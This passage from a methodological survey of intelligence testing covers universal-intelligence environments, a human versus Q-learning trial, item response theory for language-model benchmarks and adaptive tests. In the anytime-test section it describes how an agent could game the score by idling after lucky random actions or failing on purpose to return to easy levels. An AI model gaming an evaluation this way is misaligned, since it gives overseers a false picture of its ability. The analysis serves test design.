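The people and algorithms in the first human trial faced a different kind of environment, designed to have two properties that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered essential. An environment is balanced if an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is reward-sensitive if no sequence of actions can trap the agent where its actions no longer affect its rewards. Each environment in this trial is balanced on its own, whereas the AIQ test uses an extra bit to balance programs in pairs.

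Reward-sensitivity rules out the heavens and hells that Leike and Hutter used in their proofs. It makes scores easier to compare, since one unlucky early action can't ruin a whole trial. However, it excludes every situation in which a mistake is irreversible, and an evaluator concerned with safety would want to know how a system behaves in such situations.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) describe these environments in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*. Each is a set of cells connected by actions, and the agent can get from any cell to any other. Two characters, Good and Evil, start in different cells and repeat the same fixed sequence of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. An agent moving at random is equally likely to encounter either character, so its average reward is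 zero.

In one eight-cell environment, a simple agent that steps toward Good whenever Good is in a neighboring cell earned close to 0.5 per step. Q-learning slowly reached about 0.63 over 10,000 steps. An agent that could foresee Good's next move earned about 0.83.

Insa-Cabrera and his coauthors then compared rewards with complexity across many environments. To approximate K, they used a file-compression program to compress a text describing the cells and the sequence of moves, then multiplied the compressed length by the length of the sequence. Q-learning did clearly worse as this estimate rose, while the other agents were barely affected. Only Q-learning had to learn the sequence from experience, so only its task became harder with complexity. Compression is a crude substitute for K because it detects repetition but would find no pattern in the digits of π.

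### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave this kind of test to 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person faced seven environments with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at an estimated four seconds per step. The researchers also ran Q-learning on the same 20 tests.

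People saw the cells as colored squares and the characters as neutral symbols, and had to work out which character was Good. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward. The designers avoided symbols like a skull and crossbones because these would have given people a hint that Q-learning didn't get.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correlation between complexity and reward |
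|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

The difference in means was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), but with only 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for people. Scores were low enough that a large human advantage could have shown up, so the trial is evidence against one on these tasks.

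Both correlations were significant, but complexity did not predict reward very well. It accounted for about 7% of the variation in reward for people and 20% for Q-learning, calculated by squaring the correlations. Within each size of environment, the correlation was significant every time for Q-learning but only for three and six cells for people. The number of cells made no significant difference to either.

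Insa-Cabrera and colleagues list several problems with the trial. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, the complexity measure was very simple, and the sample may have been too small. They had also chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind. They reset Q-learning between exercises but could not reset people, who may have carried habits from one exercise to the next. They thought most of these problems favored Q-learning. But longer trials would not necessarily help people, because Q-learning needs many steps to learn and people already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

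They still conclude that the test is not general enough, because it does not reflect the real difference in intelligence between a person and Q-learning. They mainly blame the universal distribution, which favors simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible even in environments with a high K. They would give more weight to environments where agents build on earlier knowledge, react to one another and need social skills.

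The test was supposed to measure intelligence without reference to people, but its designers rejected the result because people hadn't scored higher. Evaluators can reasonably expect a general test to separate people from a simple algorithm, but if they keep changing the environments until it does, they are calibrating the test to human intuition.

Legg and Veness instead suspect that people did no better because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms more than people. They also object that the trial used small sets of cells instead of programs for a universal machine, so it differed greatly from Legg and Hutter's measure. This criticism is fair, but there is little reason to think people would do better on the AIQ test. When Legg and Veness looked at sampled programs of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. At four seconds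 per action, a single trial of 100,000 rounds would take a person more than four and a half days without sleep.

### A world of other agents

One proposal for richer environments is to fill them with other agents. This creates a circular problem, because the difficulty of a game depends on the opponents, and rating the opponents requires a test of intelligence. The *Darwin-Wallace distribution* is an attempt to solve it by simulating a kind of evolution. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe the procedure:

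1. Draw an environment that has room for several agents, with probability 2^(−K).
2. Draw the agents in the same way, so that most of them are very simple.
3. Let them interact for a number of steps.
4. With some fixed probability, replace the environment with a newly drawn one. Remove each agent with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and replace it with a draw from the previous generation's distribution.
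5. Return to step 3 for the next generation.

Agents that do well among their contemporaries survive longer, so later generations should be more challenging to interact with. An evaluator could then place a system in the tenth or the thousandth generation and measure its reward.

Insa-Cabrera and his coauthors regard this as a theoretical construct that seems impossible to compute. It also requires more arbitrary choices than Legg and Hutter's measure: a reference machine for environments, another for agents, the number of agents, and the rule for removing them. As a practical approximation, they suggest testing the intelligence of existing algorithms and then using those algorithms as the other agents. But a system's score then depends on which algorithms were available, much as an IQ depends on the population that took the test.

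A first step was to put simple learning algorithms together in nine-cell environments with Good and Evil. In the competitive version, agents in the same cell split the reward. In the cooperative version, team members pooled their rewards.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose instead to sample games written in a language designed for describing them. They would measure a game's complexity with a measure close to Levin's Kt. Each agent gets a fixed amount of time and decides when to stop practicing and start the scored part. An agent that reasons well but doesn't learn can skip the practice, so the test can put it on the same scale as one that learns by trial and error. Schaul et al. acknowledge that restricting the test to games makes it less general. The language also has to suit the games people care about, so people are again choosing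 the reference machine.

### Generated environments for language models

Running a full AIQ test on a language model would take a lot of compute. Testing it on 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each requires a billion actions in total, and the model would have to generate at least one token for every action. Even with 1,000 rounds per program, it would have to generate at least 10 million tokens.

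Language-model developers generate environments on a large scale, but mostly for other purposes and by other methods. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. These environments have actions, observations and rewards, as Legg and Hutter's do, but they imitate things like websites, software tools and code repositories. Some are ordinary programs with rules for checking success. In others, a neural network predicts the environment's response to each action.

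*ProgramGym* (2026) uses a DeepSeek language model to build 1,648 environments in which agents train to reproduce existing programs in C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents are scored on a separate benchmark, ProgramBench. Nobody has to assign weights to the environments, but their mix depends on what the model that writes them tends to produce, so that model has some of the influence that a reference machine has in Legg and Hutter's measure.

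Complexity also means something different here. Li and colleagues report that developers commonly raise the complexity of tasks as the agent improves. This makes sense for training, because an agent learns little from tasks that are too easy or too hard. As a measure, it has the circularity that Hernández-Orallo criticized in benchmarks whose difficulty comes from current systems. Li and colleagues also report that developers have established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but that research is lacking on how to evaluate its complexity, diversity and realism.

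*SuperARC*, a recent test of language models by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, stays closer to the original idea. It uses algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity, to define problems of increasing complexity without reference to human answers. Its designers have used it to test how well leading models compress and predict data. Those skills matter in Legg and Hutter's environments too, but there an agent also has to choose actions that reveal what it doesn't yet know.

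## Estimating task difficulty from the answers of many systems

The C-test and its successor calculate a question's difficulty from a program, before anyone takes the test. Most test-makers instead give the same questions to many test-takers and see which ones few can answer. Item response theory (IRT) is a standard way to estimate difficulty from those results. Psychologists developed it for exams, and AI researchers now use it to rank systems, shorten benchmarks and find faulty questions. IRT needs only a table of which test-takers solved which questions, not a reference machine or an estimate of K.

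### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a system solves an item (one task or question) is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes around that point. If a is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a system one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. If a is 0, every system has the same chance, so the item can't be used to measure ability.

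Suppose three systems each attempt three items many times, with these success rates:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) |
| System B | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| System C | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 88% (2) |

The numbers in brackets are log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which equal a(θ − b) according to the formula. On items 1 and 2, the log odds rise by 1 from A to B and again from B to C. On item 3, they rise by 2 each time. The three systems are therefore evenly spaced in ability. If we set A's ability at 0 and the spacing at 1, the systems' abilities are 0, 1 and 2, and the items' discriminations are 1, 1 and 2. An item's difficulty is the ability at which its log odds are 0, which is 0 for item 1 and 1 for items 2 and 3.

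In real records, most systems attempt each item only once, so the table contains only successes and failures. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The Rasch model, a simpler version of IRT, gives every item the same discrimination. More complex versions add the chance of guessing correctly.

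### An arbitrary zero

We chose to set A's ability at 0. If we added 100 to every ability and every difficulty, θ − b would stay the same, and so would every prediction. The predictions would also stay the same if we doubled all the abilities and difficulties and halved the discriminations. Data therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers set both by convention.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its discrimination at 1. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead pull the average ability in their sample toward 0 and its standard deviation toward 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that a score on the index means nothing by itself, but the differences between systems'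 scores are meaningful.

If the average ability is set at 0, a system's measured ability falls whenever stronger systems join the sample, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Legg and Hutter made the same complaint about IQ. Fixing the scale to a named benchmark or to two named systems avoids this problem. But no convention makes 0 mean "no ability", so a score 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Hernández-Orallo claims that computed difficulty has an advantage here, because a scale in bits has a zero that isn't set by convention.

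### Items that no system has solved

Suppose A, B and C each try a fourth item once, and all fail. If the item's discrimination is 1 and its difficulty is 3, the formula gives a 61% chance of this result. With a difficulty of 5 the chance is 93%, and with a difficulty of 10 it is 99.95%. Raising the difficulty always makes the result more likely, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The failures suggest that the item is too hard for these systems, but we can't tell from them by how much. For the same reason, an item that every system solves has an estimated difficulty of minus infinity, and a system that solves every item has an infinite estimated ability.

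The simplest remedy is to leave such items out. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzes 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Bulut omits the 27 problems that no run solved from the two-parameter fit. Land and Bikel drop 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one, and limit the difficulties of the remaining items to between −2 and 2.

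Bulut's main analysis gives every unsolved problem a finite difficulty by assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve, apart from what task features explain. This assumption determines much of the estimated difficulty of those problems. The only feature Bulut used on this benchmark, the project a problem came from, explained just 7% of the variation in difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo's main objection to IRT is that it can't anticipate the difficulty of an item before some system has solved it. Unsolved items matter most to an evaluator who wants to measure the next generation of systems. A mostly unsolved benchmark causes a milder version of the problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in their data, because few systems had done well on them.

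### Dependence on the systems in the sample

Estimates can also be poor for items that some systems solve if the sample of systems is small. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 25 to 1,000 systems. Errors in the item values shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of systems, so halving them takes about four times as many systems. Testing the same language model again makes that model's results more precise but does not increase the number of systems in the sample.

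Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, study this problem on a larger scale. AI benchmarks have few systems and many questions, unlike exams, which usually have many students and few questions. Using item values and ability distributions from six benchmarks, they simulated results under three versions of IRT and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item values and rankings if the sample was small or the abilities did not follow a bell curve.

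Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item values well. They advise researchers to simulate data from their own fit and check whether the method recovers the true values. Bulut did a similar check with 160 simulated leaderboards, most with only about 27 or 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. This is reassuring, but the fit gave all items the same discrimination, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate, and the simulated data followed the formula exactly, unlike real results.

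More information about each answer can partly make up for a small sample. On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option a probability, and evaluators can sometimes record the probability of the correct option instead of whether the answer was right or wrong. In one of Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, 100 systems had right-or-wrong records, and adding 50 systems with probability records reduced errors in the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong records. But when the first 100 systems had probability records, adding systems with right-or-wrong records at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong records equal weight.

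These results depend on the assumption that probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong scores and have the same average. The method also doesn't suit many current systems, because some developers don't reveal the probabilities and a model that reasons before it answers may have no single probability to record.

A sample can also be large enough and still contain the wrong systems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) re-estimates task difficulties after leaving out each of its 12 language models in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, so no single model affects them much. But each new sample shares 11 models with the original, so the test doesn't measure how much the estimates would change with 12 different models.

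Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, suggests that a question's estimated discrimination can depend heavily on which models are sampled. They used records from 6,544 language models, nearly all from an archived leaderboard. The average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high school government and politics but only 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of 0. Most of these models were probably so weak at mathematics that their correct answers were largely luck, which is a more likely explanation for the zeros than that the questions have nothing to do with mathematical ability. The same questions would probably have very different discrimination values if they were estimated from a sample of today's strongest systems.

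### Linking separate tests

Suppose two laboratories calibrate their tests on different systems, but include two of the same items. The first laboratory estimates their difficulties at 0 and 1, and the second at −1.5 and −1. A gap of 1 on the first scale is a gap of 0.5 on the second, so

first scale = 2 × second scale + 3

An item at 0.5 on the second scale is therefore at 4 on the first, and abilities convert the same way. Test-makers call the shared items linking items. Using more than two linking items reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

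Shared test-takers can also put separately calibrated items on a common scale. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split large benchmarks into sets of at least 100 items and calibrated each set separately, because fitting everything at once would have taken too much computation. Every language model had answered every item, so the researchers could align the sets by matching the models' estimated abilities.

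Linking corrects for different zeros and units, but it can't reconcile samples of systems that differ in which items are harder. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which isn't limited to text. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Coding would therefore look easier, relative to GeoBench, in a sample of mostly Claude models than in one of mostly Gemini models.

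Linking also fails if there is too little overlap. Each run in Bulut's data combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut splits the ability of each run into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the particular pair. But 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell how much each part contributes.

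| Runs analyzed | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| 35 with enough overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |

The table shows how much of the variation in ability Bulut attributes to each part. The second row covers only models that ran with at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. Its estimates are more trustworthy but still imprecise, with an interval of 54% to 93% for the model's share.

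Different test procedures can also give the same model different ability estimates. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, 22 language models had both probability records and right-or-wrong records, and the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher estimates. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 gets full credit in a right-or-wrong record but only 0.6 in a probability record. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the model's answer, average scores from the two sources became much closer.

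### Finding wrong answer keys

If the official answer to a question is wrong, good systems will fail it, and an ordinary IRT fit may give it a very high difficulty. Land and Bikel use a version of IRT that can distinguish wrong official answers from hard questions. It adds a ceiling to each item, which is the chance that even an arbitrarily strong system would match the official answer. They fit each item once with the ceiling at 100% and once at 0%, then compare how well the two fits explain the results. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger systems were less likely to match the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

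They applied this to 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong official answers. One flagged item was about business etiquette in Japan, and its official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of all flagged items, 81% were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

GPT-5.4 made these judgments by combining the verdicts of several strong models, so the 95% figure relies on language models to check other language models. The statistics also add less than one might expect, since counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer gave 91.5% precision on the top 200. A correct official answer can look wrong if the question is hard enough to mislead the strongest systems, so a person still has to check the flagged items.

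The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score the answers of other models, agreed with 78% of the wrong official answers, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Total scores can't reveal this kind of stored knowledge, because a system gets credit for matching an official answer even if that answer is wrong.

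### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues use almost the same formula to compare systems that took different tests. They treat a whole benchmark as one item and use a system's average score in place of the probability of success. Their data contain 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

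On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Since WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on it. The gap looks small because WinoGrande is easy for both models. Harder benchmarks show the difference better, and the common scale combines the evidence from all the benchmarks. The abilities of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, although the fit used no information about dates.

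Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one item, which lets them use many results published without individual answers. But splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. The estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its values are too uncertain to rank systems with similar scores. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9), so the two intervals overlap almost completely.

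### Equal accuracy, different abilities

Suppose two new systems, D and E, each try the three items from the first table once. D solves items 1 and 2, and E solves items 1 and 3, so both have an accuracy of two-thirds. But if we keep the earlier item values, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is about 0.84 for D and 1.59 for E.

E ranks above D because each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so E earns 3 of the 4 available points and D earns 2. Takayama and Shimizu derive this weighting from the two-parameter formula and show that, on a shared set of items, ability always rises with the weighted share of correct answers. Difficulty does not affect the order of D and E, and items 2 and 3 are equally difficult. Difficulty matters when systems take different items, because solving half of a hard test requires more ability than solving half of an easy one.

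Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that such numbers depend on a theory of what capability is, which evaluators rarely state. Item response theory (IRT) assumes that systems have a hidden ability and that some answers reveal more about it than others. Average accuracy also depends on a theory, because it treats every question as equally informative. Switching from accuracy to IRT therefore changes what the score means, and people may misinterpret the score if the evaluator doesn't explain the change.

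Some other theories replace a single ability with a list of skills, so that 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Jo and Wilson applied two such theories to the same answers from seven open language models. The second gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning than the first because it included an extra skill, world knowledge, to which some of the failures could be attributed.

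They also criticize all these theories for assuming that mistakes are random. Language models fail in systematic ways when someone rewords a question, changes the settings or adds irrelevant context. If a single team writes the whole benchmark in the same style, adding more questions won't average out these effects.

Jo and Wilson consider two replies. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, so a simple average is good enough if it tracks useful progress. They answer that even a rough tool involves assumptions about which differences matter, and that stating them need not slow anyone down. The second is that a score should predict what happens in real use, whether or not it corresponds to an interpretable ability. They agree that prediction matters more in the end, but think an explicit theory makes it easier to see what a score predicts.

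In practice, the choice between IRT and plain accuracy often has little effect on rankings. In Jo and Wilson's own tests, the two generally put the seven models in the same order. Bulut's ability estimates from a two-parameter model correlate at 0.995 with those from the Rasch model, which ranks runs by the number of problems solved. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between IRT estimates and ordinary scores on several safety benchmarks.

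The differences are larger among systems with similar scores. Li and colleagues found that 23 to 31% of the models they evaluated moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, though ten places is a small move in a sample of more than 3,000 models. On one safety benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their IRT ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The formula may explain part of that range, because estimates grow without limit as a system approaches a perfect score, and one or two mistakes can then change them greatly.

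The objection is strongest where evaluators care about unusual abilities. IRT gives the most weight to items that best separate strong systems from weak ones in the current sample. Items that test a rare skill will get little weight if the skill does not correlate with general ability, however important it is. Evaluators can estimate a separate ability for such a skill, but they have to decide in advance which skills to treat this way.

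### Calibrated and computed difficulty compared

Calibration needs no reference machine, so the first of the four questions, whether rankings depend on arbitrary choices, is now about the choice of items and the sample of systems. The scale's zero and unit never affect the order of systems. If every system takes the same items and all items have the same discrimination, the sample doesn't affect the order either, because the system with more correct answers always ranks higher. The sample matters once discriminations vary or systems take different items. The choice of items always matters. If each of two systems can solve an item that the other can't, an evaluator can put either one first by choosing items of the right kind, much as Leike and Hutter could by choosing a machine.

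Computed difficulty has the same weakness with respect to items, and it also depends on the choice of reference model. The rankings in Hernández-Orallo's test hardly changed when he switched reference models, but the difficulties of individual questions changed enormously. Difficulties calibrated on a large and varied sample of systems are probably more stable, though nobody has tested the two methods on the same items with new samples of systems.

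Calibration is much easier to apply to real systems than computed difficulty. It works for any task with a clear result, such as coding or mathematics, and Ho and colleagues' fit takes a few seconds at most once the scores exist. Computed difficulty so far covers only series-continuation tasks, but it can give a value to a question that every system fails. An evaluator could combine the two by calibrating the items that some systems solve, checking how well computed difficulty predicts those values, and extending the relationship to unsolved items. The extension would be least certain for the hardest items.

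Calibrated scales have somewhat better evidence on the third question, whether scores predict success outside the test. Ho and colleagues took the language models that METR had also tested and used about 60% of them to relate ability to METR's measure, the length of software task a model can complete. On the remaining models, ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

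A more detailed fit does not always predict better. Bulut predicted the results of 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. These predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 when each run was predicted from the average score of the same model's other runs.

The main outside evidence for computed difficulty is that Hernández-Orallo's test agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index. That comparison uses a calibrated scale as the standard, and METR's measure is itself a test, so both sets of evidence show how well tests predict other tests.

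## Tests that choose the next task from earlier results

Once evaluators know how difficult each item is, they can give different systems different items. Suppose a test has eleven items, one at each whole-number difficulty from −5 to 5, all with a discrimination of 1. According to the IRT formula, a system with an ability of 4 has a 93% chance of solving all seven items from −5 to 1, and a system with an ability of 5 has a 97% chance. Those seven items make up most of the test but do little to distinguish the two systems. Similarly, the hardest items are of little use for testing a weak system, because it will almost certainly fail them.

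An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each item based on earlier results. Psychologists choose from a bank of items calibrated on the results of earlier test-takers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to measure agents they knew nothing about without relying on such results, so in 2010 they designed an adaptive test whose levels are set by computed complexity.

### The anytime test

They call it an anytime test because an evaluator can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which should become more accurate the longer the test runs. The agent might be a person who needs seconds to act or a program that needs microseconds, and it might be brilliant or hopeless. The test therefore starts at the bottom, with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond, and repeats four steps:

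1. Pick an unused environment whose complexity is at most the current level and at least the level minus 1. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, which is between −1 and 1.
3. Change the level by half the reward times the level.
4. Lengthen the time limit by half.

The score is the average of the recorded rewards. Complexity here is a version of Levin's Kt adapted for environments. Every environment is balanced, so random actions earn an average reward of zero.

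Suppose the first four rewards are 0, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5:

| Round | Time limit (microseconds) | Level | Reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 × 1.3 = 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 1.56 | −0.5 | 1.56 × 0.75 = 1.17 |

If the evaluator stopped the test here, the score would be 0.5/4, or 0.125.

Several of the rules are meant to prevent cheating. The agent never meets the same environment twice, so it can't raise its score by memorizing one. It could still act at random until its average happened to be positive and then do nothing for the rest of the round. To discourage this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If an agent takes ten actions in the first half of the time limit and then stops, only the first five count.

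An agent could also fail on purpose to get back to easy levels. If every success raised the level by a fixed step and every failure lowered it by the same step, an agent could earn a reward of 1 in an easy environment, take −0.01 in the next, and repeat. It would average almost 0.5 without facing a hard environment. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and the agent needs a reward of about −0.67 to undo that, so the same strategy averages only 0.17. The ban on repeats limits it further, because the easy environments eventually run out. An agent that wants a low score can still get one by failing throughout.

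### Early zeros

The time limit exceeds one second only after 35 increases, so an agent that needs a full second to act gets zero reward in each of the first 35 environments. Those rounds take about three seconds in total, but each counts as much in the average as a later round that lasts several minutes.

A test of 50 rounds takes about 21 minutes. A person who earned zero in the first 35 rounds and 0.5 in each of the last 15 would score 0.15, while a fast program that earned 0.5 in every round would score 0.5. Running the test for longer barely helps, because each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. After 70 rounds, which would take 49 days, the person's 35 zeros would still be half of the results being averaged.

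Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recognize that slow agents will collect many zeros. They suggest starting with a longer time limit when the evaluator knows something about the agent, but then its score can't be compared with that of an agent that started at a microsecond. They also define a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is probably intelligent but slow. But the untimed version can take a very long time with such an agent.

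### An agent at level 2 and an agent at level 20

A more basic problem with the average reward is that the test keeps changing the level until the agent's successes and failures roughly balance, so agents that settle at very different levels can have the same average. Suppose one agent alternates between rewards of 0.5 and −0.4, which move it from level 20 to level 25 and back. If another agent gets the same rewards while moving between levels 2 and 2.5, both have an average reward of 0.05.

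The stronger agent earns more because it climbs for longer. Both agents earn 0.5 a round while climbing, but the stronger one takes about 13 rounds to get from level 1 to level 20, and the weaker one takes only about three to reach level 2. Over 50 rounds, they would average about 0.17 and 0.08. The score ranks them correctly, but the gap comes entirely from the climb and shrinks as the test goes on. The agent that keeps failing on purpose to stay near level 1 would also average 0.17, if there were enough easy environments.

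Using the level as the score would not work either. Even a random agent's level rises without limit in the long run, because the test moves up whenever it runs out of unused environments at the current level. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest looking at how rewards changed with the level, but only as extra information about how the test went.

A plot of success against difficulty would be more useful than the average. In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) proposes scoring agents from such a plot instead of using an adaptive test. If a task's difficulty is the length of its shortest acceptable policy, an agent whose own program is 80 bits long can't succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, because then an 80-bit policy would be enough. Every agent's curve therefore drops to zero at some difficulty, and the area under it can serve as a score. This guarantee no longer holds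 if difficulty includes running time, and it has little practical use for a language model, whose parameters take up billions of bits.

The trial in which people and Q-learning earned similar rewards did not test how well the adaptive algorithm works. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that the prototype did not adapt its complexity to the agent. They were still working on new prototypes in 2012, after the end of the project's funding period, which the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists as December 2011.

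### Choosing the most informative item

Adaptive tests on a calibrated bank have had far more practical use. They usually choose items by Fisher information, which measures how much an answer is expected to narrow down the system's ability. It equals the square of the rate at which the chance of success changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result. For the two-parameter IRT formula, this works out to

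I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's chance of solving it. If a is 1 and the difficulty matches the system's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. If the item is three units too easy or too hard, the information is only 0.045, because the evaluator could have predicted the answer.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 45 items well matched to the system's ability, or 246 items that are three units away from it. Matching matters more when discrimination is higher. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 when both match the system's ability, but only about a fifth as much when both are three units away.

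ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues built from their calibrated benchmarks, starts with an assumed ability of 0 and gives the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, it re-estimates ability and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left. It assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, which keeps the early estimates finite. The test stops when the standard error is small enough, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

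Li and colleagues calibrated the items on 90% of their language models and tested ATLAS on the rest. The table compares ATLAS, set to stop at a standard error of 0.1, with 100 items chosen at random. The errors are average differences from the results of the full test.

| Benchmark | Items ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, random |
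|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Abilities run from about −3 to 3, so these errors are small. HellaSwag has 5,600 items, and ATLAS needed fewer than 1% of them. But much of that saving doesn't depend on adaptation, since 100 random items predict a model's accuracy about as well as ATLAS does. Adaptation helps more in estimating ability. If the error from random items shrinks with the square root of their number, matching ATLAS's ability estimates would take about 230 random items on HellaSwag but only about 116 on WinoGrande, where ATLAS used 70.

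The stopping rule also seems to underestimate the error on two of the three benchmarks. A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average was almost twice that on WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

### An adaptive medical exam

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 language models on 2,815 medical questions from a non-public Chinese exam bank. The question difficulties came from the earlier answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and took about 8 minutes per model instead of almost 7 hours. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. For the 34 models still available in February 2026, the estimates also correlated at about 0.83 with scores on open-ended medical questions.

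Here too, shortening the test saved more than choosing the questions adaptively did. When Zheng and colleagues simulated test-takers of widely varying ability, the adaptive method needed 58 questions to reach a standard error of about 0.32, and random selection needed 89. Most questions in the bank have similar difficulties, so an adaptive test has little variety to choose from.

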